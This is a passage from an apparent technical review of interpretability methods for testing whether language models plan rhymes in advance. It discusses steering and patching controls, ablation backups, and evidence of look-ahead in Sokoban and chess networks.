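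$$\frac{P(A \mid f)}{P(B \mid f)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(f \mid A)}{P(f \mid B)}$$

Researchers estimate the prior odds, $P(A)/P(B)$, by sampling second lines without intervening and counting the endings. The last ratio is harder to estimate because, as in the "rabbit" and "habit" example, it can't be calculated from the model's own couplets.

Steering offers a way around this. Researchers steer the newline towards "night" and multiply together the probabilities that the steered model gives to the forced tokens:

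$$P(f \mid A) \approx \prod_i P(f_i \mid \text{first line},\, f_{<i},\, \text{steered towards } A)$$

They do the same for "light". These estimates come from edited runs but are used to predict the endings of unedited runs, so the predictions may not match the actual endings.

Here is a calculation with invented numbers. An undisturbed model writes "night" three times as often as "light". It gives "The lantern's glow" a probability of 0.002 when steered towards "night" and 0.016 when steered towards "light". The benchmark odds are $3 \times 0.002/0.016 = 0.375$, so a forecast of "night" should fall from 0.75 to 0.27. Suppose the model still writes "night" 70% of the time after the forced words. The share of the predicted revision that took place is

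$$r = \frac{\log(\text{observed odds} / \text{prior odds})}{\log(\text{benchmark odds} / \text{prior odds})} = \frac{\log(2.33/3)}{\log(0.375/3)} \approx 0.12$$

A value near 1 fits a forecast, and a value near 0 fits a held target. If steering doesn't affect the intermediate tokens, the two likelihoods are equal and the benchmark predicts no revision. The test can't be run in that case, but the equal likelihoods are evidence against both a plan and a forecast that guides the wording.

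Steering can bias the benchmark in either direction. If it only partly succeeds, the lines steered towards "night" and "light" will be too similar, and the benchmark will predict too small a revision, which makes a plan harder to detect. Keeping only the steered lines that reached the intended word wouldn't help, because the estimate would then depend on which endings the model produced. Predicting too large a revision is more worrying, because it can make a forecast look like a plan. This could happen if the vector for "light" also carries the subject of lamps and lanterns, which would make "The lantern's glow" look like stronger evidence for "light" than it is. Researchers could check for this by giving the forced words to a separate model and comparing its odds for the two endings.

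A low $r$ still isn't enough, because a model might ignore the forced words and put "night" at the end of a line that doesn't lead to it. The test also has to examine the tokens after the forced ones. If a forecaster gives "night" a probability of 0.27 after "The lantern's glow", some next words will raise that probability and others will lower it, but the average over the words it might write is still 0.27. A model working towards "night" should choose words that raise the probability again. Researchers have to calculate this probability from the steered likelihoods or from an outside reader, because a model's own probabilities average out in this way whatever process produces them.

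### A rhyme that survives because the model can look it up

A model can keep to the same rhyme family after its context is disturbed, even without a plan, because it can attend back to the rhyme cue, as in the Qwen3 circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced.

Jacopin's steering experiments on small models show how misleading the result can be. His edit at the newline made the line start with the injected word, which is effectively forcing an unexpected first token. The table shows how often the line still ended with a word from the poem's own rhyme family.

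| Model and edit | Lines opening with the injected word | Lines keeping the poem's own rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, no edit | 0 of 720 | 220 of 720 |
| Gemma 2 2B, "around" injected | 638 of 720 | 164 of 720 |
| Gemma 2 2B, "around" injected and the natural rhyme suppressed | 703 of 720 | 188 of 720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, no edit | 1 of 540 | 61 of 540 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, "that" injected and the natural rhyme suppressed | 470 of 540 | 70 of 540 |

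The rhyme largely survived. Only the fall to 164 passed Jacopin's corrected threshold for significance, and the direction of that change varied across the four prompts. The edit didn't simply make the Gemma model incoherent, since the share of lines that repeated a word three or more times rose only from 2.6% to 3.5%, well within chance. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the newline's whole state had almost no effect on the rhyme, so the model wasn't relying on a target stored there. The rhyme's survival is more simply explained by the model looking back at "about" than by a target that holds under disturbance.

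Researchers can avoid this problem by tracking one word within the rhyme family, because the sound of "tight" doesn't favour "night" over "light". Even then, a model that ignored "rabbit" until the last word could still recover it from the first line, using the sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot. Editing the newline from "rabbit" to "habit" before the disturbance would rule out that explanation, because nothing in the first line would lead the model back to "habit".

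The other option is to block the second line's access to the first. Gemma3 27B can rhyme without attending to the cue, the last word of the first line, as long as it can attend to the newline. However, the newline's state stays fixed while the model writes, so a model could retrieve a word from it at the end, just as it could retrieve a sound from the cue. Blocking the cue therefore shows where the model stores the target, but the compensating words are needed to show that the model is working towards it.

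### The full test on couplets

Several couplet experiments include parts of this test. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, the new rhyme held even though the preceding words had been written for the old one, but only the last word was left to write, so the model could not compensate for the mismatch along the way. Ma and Rui supplied the first three words of each second line but didn't choose them to favour one rhyme over another, and they counted rhyme families rather than specific words.

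Neither these studies nor those by Lindsey, Maar, Jacopin and their respective colleagues combine a disturbance that favours another word, room to recover, and a count of specific words. An experiment that did could proceed as follows:

1. Choose first lines after which the model divides its endings between two rhyming words, with neither so dominant that a forecast would barely move.
2. Steer the newline towards each word in turn and calculate the likelihood of many candidate openings. Keep openings that are perhaps five to twenty times as likely under one word as under the other.
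3. Check that people can complete each opening sensibly with either word.
4. Force each opening, with the newline unedited in some runs and edited towards the less favoured word in others. Sample several hundred completions of each.
5. Compare the frequency of each last word with the benchmark, and check whether the words after the opening lead back towards the target.
6. Repeat the runs with the second line's attention to the first line blocked, leaving only the newline.

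The runs need at least three controls. Openings of the same length that suit both words equally would show how much any interruption disturbs the model. A random edit of the same size at the newline would show how much damage the editing itself does. Replacing the newline's state with an average over many first lines would show how often the model produces each word after each opening when no particular target is stored there. A target has held only if the model produces it more often than in this third control.

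Small models are poor candidates for this test. Jacopin reports that forcing them to use a rhyme word they wouldn't normally choose reduced their rhyme rate to between 1% and 26%, so their failures would be weak evidence about planning. Gemma3 27B is the best open candidate, because edits at its newline change the rhyme and Maar and colleagues had some success there with single words. Anthropic could run the same test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where injecting a word has the strongest reported effect.

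### Blocked routes in Sokoban

In a poem, it is hard to say how many good routes to "night" remain after an awkward opening. This is easier in games, because researchers can work out the alternative routes in advance.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares in a small walled grid. A careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error and has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

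The researchers trained linear probes to read two things about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either reading could also be "never". Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. To edit a route, the researchers added a probe's vector for the desired reading to the state at a square.

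They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. Using vectors from trained probes, they added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

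| Route edited | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each rate covers 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In most rows, nearly a third of the edits with untrained probes also succeeded, so any disturbance strong enough to turn the agent away from the short route produces part of the effect. Box edits in the third layer show the clearest contrast between trained and untrained probes.

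These results are relevant to couplets because the researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the agent supplied the remaining moves and still solved the level. The couplet test is meant to detect this kind of compensation, in which the same end is reached by steps that the edit didn't dictate. However, the edit along the short route stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have kept to the long route once that edit was removed.

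The researchers also changed the board itself during play. In some handmade levels, they added a wall that blocked an obvious route from a box to a marked square, and the decoded plan changed to go around it. These are illustrative examples, so they show that the agent can re-plan but not how reliably it does so.

Plans also changed when the board stayed the same. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for its first five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the decoded plans became more accurate. In one example, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the way to another box, then switched to a longer route. In another, it first planned to push two boxes to the same square, then changed the destination of one of them. An ideal forecast would not change without new evidence, so these revisions look more like a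 search for a workable route. A forecast that takes several rounds to calculate could also improve in this way, but the edits show that the agent acts on the routes it represents.

In Sokoban, the equivalent of the rhyme cue is the marked squares, which are visible at every step, so the agent doesn't have to remember where the boxes should go. The evidence for planning comes from how it revises the routes. When the researchers removed the agent's figure from the board, it still formed routes between boxes and squares, but in some cases the plan later disappeared.

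The agent's success doesn't mean that language models do the same. The agent trained for 250 million steps on the consequences of its own moves, in a game that penalizes failing to look ahead. A model trained on existing text gets no comparable penalty for planning an ending it can't reach.

### Future moves in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a move that a chess network might play later affects the one it chooses now. They used Leela Chess Zero's neural network without the program's usual search, so it picked each move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

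"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela Chess Zero on 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each puzzle was paired with a slightly altered board that changed the stronger network's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker one. The experiment then patched the stronger network's run on the original board by copying in its internal state for one square from the altered board. Patching the square where the player's piece would land on the third move, counting the opponent's reply as the second, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10. A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

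One attention head often moves information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

These experiments are closer to the tests of "a" and "an" than to a disturbance test. They show that a represented future move influences the present one, but the altered boards change which move is best, so a good player should abandon the old line. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that the network can consider several future branches. It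 also reports influence from the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh near the limit.

The chess network also receives each position separately and keeps nothing from the previous move, so it can't carry a target from one move to the next. If the opponent replied unexpectedly and the network still played for the same checkmate, it would have found that checkmate again from the new position, much as a language model can find its rhyme again by looking back to the rhyme cue.

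### A claim of irrevocable commitment

Jacopin (2026) makes the strongest claim about persistence in language models in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, an April preprint that he corrected in July. He argues that small transformers commit to an answer in their early layers, attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer reverses it, even when the answer is wrong. He calls this pattern prolepsis, from a Greek word for anticipation.

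The first version described its edits as acting on a "planning site" like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The corrected version places that site at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, as in his September experiments. "Early" in the rhyme results therefore refers to layers within the computation of one token, not to words written before the rhyme.

Jacopin's direct test of irrevocability used a single poem and Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. At the last token, he suppressed the natural rhyme and injected "around", which gave that word a probability of 0.457. In the same pass, he injected "back" in layers 23 to 25 only, at up to twice the strength. "Back" reached a probability of 0.000014, "around" rose slightly to 0.509, and the attention head he was monitoring didn't respond.

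The head's lack of response isn't evidence of commitment, because the head is in layer 21 and an edit that starts in layer 23 can't affect it. The failure of "back" is more informative, but there is no control in which he injects "back" in those layers without first injecting "around". In his other tests, an injection in layer 16 raised its word's probability by a factor of 160,000, compared with 610 in layer 25, so the attempt to install "back" may have failed because it came too late to have much effect on any prompt.

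His evidence from factual recall has a similar problem. In Llama 3.2 1B, he replaced the state at the subject of a factual statement with the state for another subject. Doing this in the first four layers changed 22.5% of predictions, while doing it in the last four changed none of 596. He concludes that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12. But by then the later tokens may have already copied what they need from the subject, much as the newline takes over from the rhyme cue in Gemma-3-27B.

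Jacopin acknowledges that irrevocability might be a general property of the residual stream, in which later layers refine a strong prediction and rarely reverse it. Testing whether a model holds a target through a line would also require tokens between the commitment and the target. His experiment has none, so the model never has a chance to take another route.

### Holding a target or failing to revise it

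Even with a whole line to write, a model that always ended on its first choice wouldn't necessarily be planning. Bratman's account of intention requires people to reconsider when they can no longer do what they intended. A model that wrote "night" after "The lantern's glow became a blinding" would be showing rigidity. Researchers therefore need disturbances of different severity:

| Forced words | Forecast | Plan | Failure to revise |
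|---|---|---|---|
| Suit both endings equally | Target keeps its probability | Target keeps its probability | Target keeps its probability |
| Favour another ending but leave a good route to the target | Target loses about as much as the benchmark predicts | Target loses little, and later words lead back to it | Target loses little, but later words don't adapt |
| Leave no sensible route to the target | Model writes another ending | Model writes another ending | Model writes the target anyway |

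The Qwen3 models' output "a accountant" resembles the last column, because the models kept the noun even though it didn't fit the article. The Sokoban agent is a better example of planning because it abandoned routes that couldn't work and found new ones.

A model can also represent a good continuation and fail to act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' methods to chess puzzles it calls "forgotten", to test whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences among moves, override look-ahead. The same could happen in a couplet if "The lantern's glow" suggests "light" so strongly that the model writes it while still representing its target, "night". Researchers who looked only at the last word would then mistake a held target for a revised forecast. They would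 also have to read the model's state after the forced words and check whether "night" is still represented and still affects the words that follow.

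## Whether the model uses the edited pathway on its own

In most of the couplet experiments, researchers inject a new target word into the model and observe how the line ends. If the line ends in "green" after they inject that word at the newline, the edited state was sufficient to produce the ending. This doesn't show that the model uses the newline state to choose its endings when nobody edits it.

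Researchers use ablation to test whether a state is necessary, removing it and checking whether the ordinary ending disappears. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line ended in "habit", so the suppressed features mattered for the choice of word but not for the rhyme.

An ablation can also miss a state that the model uses, because another part of the model may take over. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found components in language models that are normally inactive but start working when researchers remove another component. Gemma3 27B may have a similar backup for rhyme, since it rhymed well as long as the second line could attend to either the last word of the first line or the newline. Removing only one would have little effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Removing both shows that the model needs at least one,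 but it doesn't show which one the model uses when it has both.

### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

Success in a sufficiency test can mislead too, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed for patches that change a state along a single direction. If $a$ is the state in the run under study, $a'$ the state in the donor run and $v$ a vector of length 1, the patched state is

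$$a + \big((a' - a)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. The output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first value is disconnected because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were not. Only the third value passes the input to the output.

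The table shows what happens when researchers patch a run with input 1, using a donor run with input 5.

| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the output expected from a direction that carries the input to the output, although neither of the values it combines does this in an ordinary run. The two runs differ in the first value, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second value. The second value becomes 2, which no input would produce, and this adds 4 to the output. The third value, which normally determines the output, is still 1.

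Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text ends just before naming the person John gave milk to. The model has to supply "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names, first in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to this task, then in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name.

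| What the patch replaces | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, a part of the direction counts as disconnected if the three main heads that copy the name can't read it. Patching the full direction, the direction without its disconnected part, or the whole state has similar effects there. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. An effective direction could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers.

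They consider the residual stream less prone to this problem than an MLP, which a signal can bypass, because everything the model computes at a position passes through the residual stream there.

This is reassuring for the couplet studies, most of which edit the residual stream. Ma and Rui also replace the whole state, so their patches can't combine half of one direction with half of another. Average-difference steering is partly protected too, because two groups of ordinary first lines hardly differ along a dormant direction, and the difference between their averages therefore contains almost none of it. Patching and steering both redirect the rhyme at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, which makes this artefact an unlikely explanation there. Edits to transcoder features are less protected, because researchers can add a feature's output direction where the model would never have activated the feature.

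### The reply and later work

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that the results are facts about the geometry of a network's representations, which a good method should discover. Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used.

They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects directions that are obviously sound. In the small network, the third value carries the signal, so $(0, 0, 1)$ should pass. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, while patching with the full direction raises it to 5.

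That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling that part to length 1. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the output becomes 5. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also gives 5 after the same treatment, since only one direction in the hidden values affects the output. The small network therefore shows how the artefact arises but is too simple to show whether the test detects it.

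Wu, Geiger and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments on real models. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as an effect of about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half is significant. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other pair.

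Both sides accept that patches of this kind can work, and they disagree largely about what to call the result. That matters less here than whether the model uses the same pathway without the patch. If the pathway carries no information in an unedited run, the patch's success isn't evidence that the model plans its couplets that way.

Later work treats the problem as a matter of degree. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common kinds of edit, including average-difference patching. All three produced states measurably different from those the model produces by itself. To see how this can happen, suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the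 circle.

Grant and colleagues don't consider every edited state that differs from natural ones a problem. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, and harmful if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the result the researchers predicted. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim. An edit that makes Haiku write "green" supports the claim that researchers can control the ending, even if no text would produce the edited state. It gives weaker support to a claim about how Haiku normally writes. Grant and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues, who multiplied some feature values by up to 15, as an example of edits that may go too far. They also propose a training penalty that keeps edited states closer to natural ones, but describe it as an initial step.

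Patching a whole state doesn't avoid the problem entirely. The "fear" newline state in Ma and Rui's experiment comes from a real run, but ordinary text would not produce it after a line ending in "fright".

### What the controls rule out

Ma and Rui ran their two control patches, one with zeros and one with the weather sentence, at the last word of the first line. With these controls, the donor's rhyme almost never appeared at any layer, and the upper limit of the 95% interval was at most 17%. With the real patch, the rate at which the donor's rhyme appeared reached 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B on the "fright" and "fear" prompts.

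They report these two controls only for the last word, not for the newline, where the claim about planning is more interesting. As controls at the newline, they replaced the outputs of randomly chosen attention heads, or of heads chosen for the comma, and neither set ever produced the donor's rhyme. Testing a zero or unrelated state at the newline would also serve as an ablation if researchers counted how often the *original* rhyme survived.

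As a control on his feature edits, Jacopin replaced the injected feature in three of his seven test cases with ten random features from the same layer, then with ten random directions of the same length. None of the 60 substitutes raised the probability of the target word above 0.00007, while the original features raised it to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.009 in Qwen3-0.6B.

Jacopin also checked whether each random feature promoted the word it was most closely associated with. In Qwen3-0.6B, one random feature raised its word's probability to 0.0023, about a quarter of what the real feature achieved. He therefore doesn't count that case as evidence that the rhyme feature has a special effect.

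Finally, he ran the procedure on versions of Gemma 2 2B with random weights. The edit had multiplied the target's probability by almost ten million in the trained model, but the largest increase was 3.5-fold with newly generated random weights and 99-fold with the trained weights shuffled. The procedure evidently can't produce the full effect in a network that has learned nothing.

As controls for his patching experiment, he replaced a newline's state with an identical copy and patched a position in the middle of a line, where the two poems had identical states. Neither patch changed anything, as expected. An earlier version of the program had failed the mid-line check, which exposed a bug. He also took states from poems whose third line ended in a different word with the same rhyme. The original rhyme then appeared in 114 of 420 lines, compared with 136 without the patch, a difference that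 could be chance ($p = 0.11$).

Controls that use random edits and untrained networks show that an effect depends on what researchers insert and on what the model has learned, but not that the model produces the same thing without intervention. A pathway that the model never uses on its own could also pass these controls, since random edits would rarely activate it and an untrained network might not have it.

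### Suppressing features that weren't active

In all seven of Jacopin's test cases, every feature he meant to suppress already had an activation of zero at the last token of the prompt, where nearly all of his edits had their effect. His edits there were therefore not turning down an active representation of the natural rhyme, even though the name "suppress-and-inject" implies that they were.

Setting an inactive feature to $-s$ subtracts the feature's output direction without removing any existing activity, which can push the model away from a word it was already unlikely to write. The experiment therefore combines a positive injection and a negative one, and neither tests whether a feature is necessary. In the experiment on Haiku, by contrast, the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the newline.

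The negative half of the edit, the "suppression", could still be important. When Jacopin reran three Qwen3 cases without it, one kept 96% of the full effect, another about a third, and the last about one-fourteenth. A reader who knew only that suppression was essential in the last case might infer that the model had been holding the natural rhyme, but there was no natural rhyme there to suppress.

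In an earlier version of his analysis, three of the Gemma features appeared active at that token, at strengths of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. But the program had read the model's state after the MLP, and the transcoder had been trained on the state before it. With the correct input, all three readings were exactly zero. In one Qwen3-1.7B case, two of the features really were active at newlines, but turning them down there didn't make the injected word more likely.

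### Strength, choice of feature and tiny baselines

Researchers' choice of either how strong to make an edit or which feature to inject can reverse the conclusion. The table gives Jacopin's best result for five of his seven cases, after he tried eight strengths at every position. In the transcoder column, K stands for thousand.

| Model and transcoder | Best strength | Target's probability before | After | Increase |
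|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426K features | 25 | 0.00000005 | 0.48 | 9,974,880 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524K features | 25 | 0.000001 | 0.85 | 806,260 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16K features per layer | 25 | 0.0000003 | 0.009 | 33,860 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20K features per layer | 1 | 0.00000003 | 0.000005 | 157 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20K features per layer | 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 | 16 times |

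In the fourth row, every increase in strength above 1 made the edit less effective. A researcher who used a strength of 25 throughout would have found good results in the first three rows but underestimated how effective the edit could be in the fourth.

The last column is the most misleading. After a 157-fold increase, the model would still write the target only about once in 200,000 attempts, and even the 33,860-fold increase leaves the target's probability below 1%. Jacopin had planned to treat any random edit that raised the target's probability more than tenfold as a failed control. Many random edits did so when the target was a common word such as "that", because almost any edit at the last token makes common words somewhat more likely. He switched to an absolute limit and reported the change.

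The choice of feature mattered more than the strength. For the third row, he first injected the feature most strongly associated with the rhyme family, which made the target only 3.5 times as likely. Injecting the feature closest to the target word instead made it 33,860 times as likely. In other cases the first method worked better, by a factor of three, so there is no obvious rule for choosing the feature. Published experiments that inject one hand-picked feature don't show how much the result would vary with another.

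Steering vectors have a related problem, which is that their length varies between models. Jacopin measured it as 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier of 1.5 therefore adds very different amounts, so comparisons between models should account for the size of the states that the vector is added to.

### What a null result can exclude

Finding no effect is informative only if the experiment would probably have detected an effect of the size in dispute. Jacopin's first test of whole lines used one prompt and 20 lines per condition. If none of the 20 unedited lines ends in the new rhyme, the 95% interval for the true rate reaches about 17%. At least 8 of the 20 edited lines would have to end in the new rhyme for their interval to lie entirely above that. The test would therefore have missed most effects below 40%.

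A reviewer asked for this calculation, and Jacopin repeated the experiment with up to 720 lines per condition. The smallest detectable rate fell to between 1.3% and 6.1%, depending on the model and transcoder. This limit was highest where the unedited model already produced the new rhyme in 21 lines, because an effect has to be distinguishable from that baseline. All these limits are far below the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues reported for Haiku, so the experiment would have easily detected an effect of that size.

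Taking more samples doesn't help if the edit itself is ineffective. With the first feature he tried in Qwen3-0.6B, Jacopin could have sampled thousands of lines and found no effect. A null result therefore needs to come with the smallest effect the experiment could detect and evidence that the same kind of edit works somewhere in that model.

### Whether Gemma reads the newline in an ordinary run

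Ma and Rui end their study by asking whether Gemma-3-27B reads the rhyme from the newline whenever it writes a couplet, or whether the newline influences the rhyme only when researchers patch it.

Some results suggest that the model uses the newline pathway on its own. Patching the last word of the first line stops changing the second line's rhyme at around layer 30, even though the newline is unedited. The second line keeps its original rhyme while the upper layers at the last word carry a different one, so the model must be getting the rhyme from elsewhere. The newline is the obvious candidate, but the second line's tokens could also have read the rhyme from the last word's lower layers, which a patch at layer 35 leaves unchanged.

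Ma and Rui suggest two ways to test this. One is to steer the five heads that carry the rhyme to the newline, but adding a signal to those heads would again show only what the pathway can do. The other is causal scrubbing (Chan and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers replace internal states with states from other inputs wherever their hypothesis implies that the difference shouldn't matter, then check whether the model behaves as before. Here they could replace the newline's state with one from another first line that has the same rhyme, and replace what the second line reads from the first line's last word with material from unrelated lines. If the model still rhymed as usual, that would show that the newline's state from an ordinary run is enough by itself. However, the model might use the newline only as a backup when the last word is unusable.

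To rule that out, researchers would have to prevent any backup from responding:

1. Collect couplets that Gemma-3-27B wrote without any edit, and keep those whose second line leaves several endings open.
2. Run each couplet again up to its last word. Replace only what the second line's tokens read from the newline, using newline states that follow first lines with various other rhymes.
3. Hold everything those tokens read from the last word of the first line at its value in the unedited run, so that this route can't compensate.
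4. Measure how far the probability of the original rhyme family falls.
5. Repeat the procedure with the two positions exchanged.

If changing the newline's contribution sharply lowers the probability, the model was getting the rhyme from the newline when it wrote the couplet. If only changing the last word's contribution lowers it, the model did not get the rhyme from the newline in the unedited run and did so only because of the patch.
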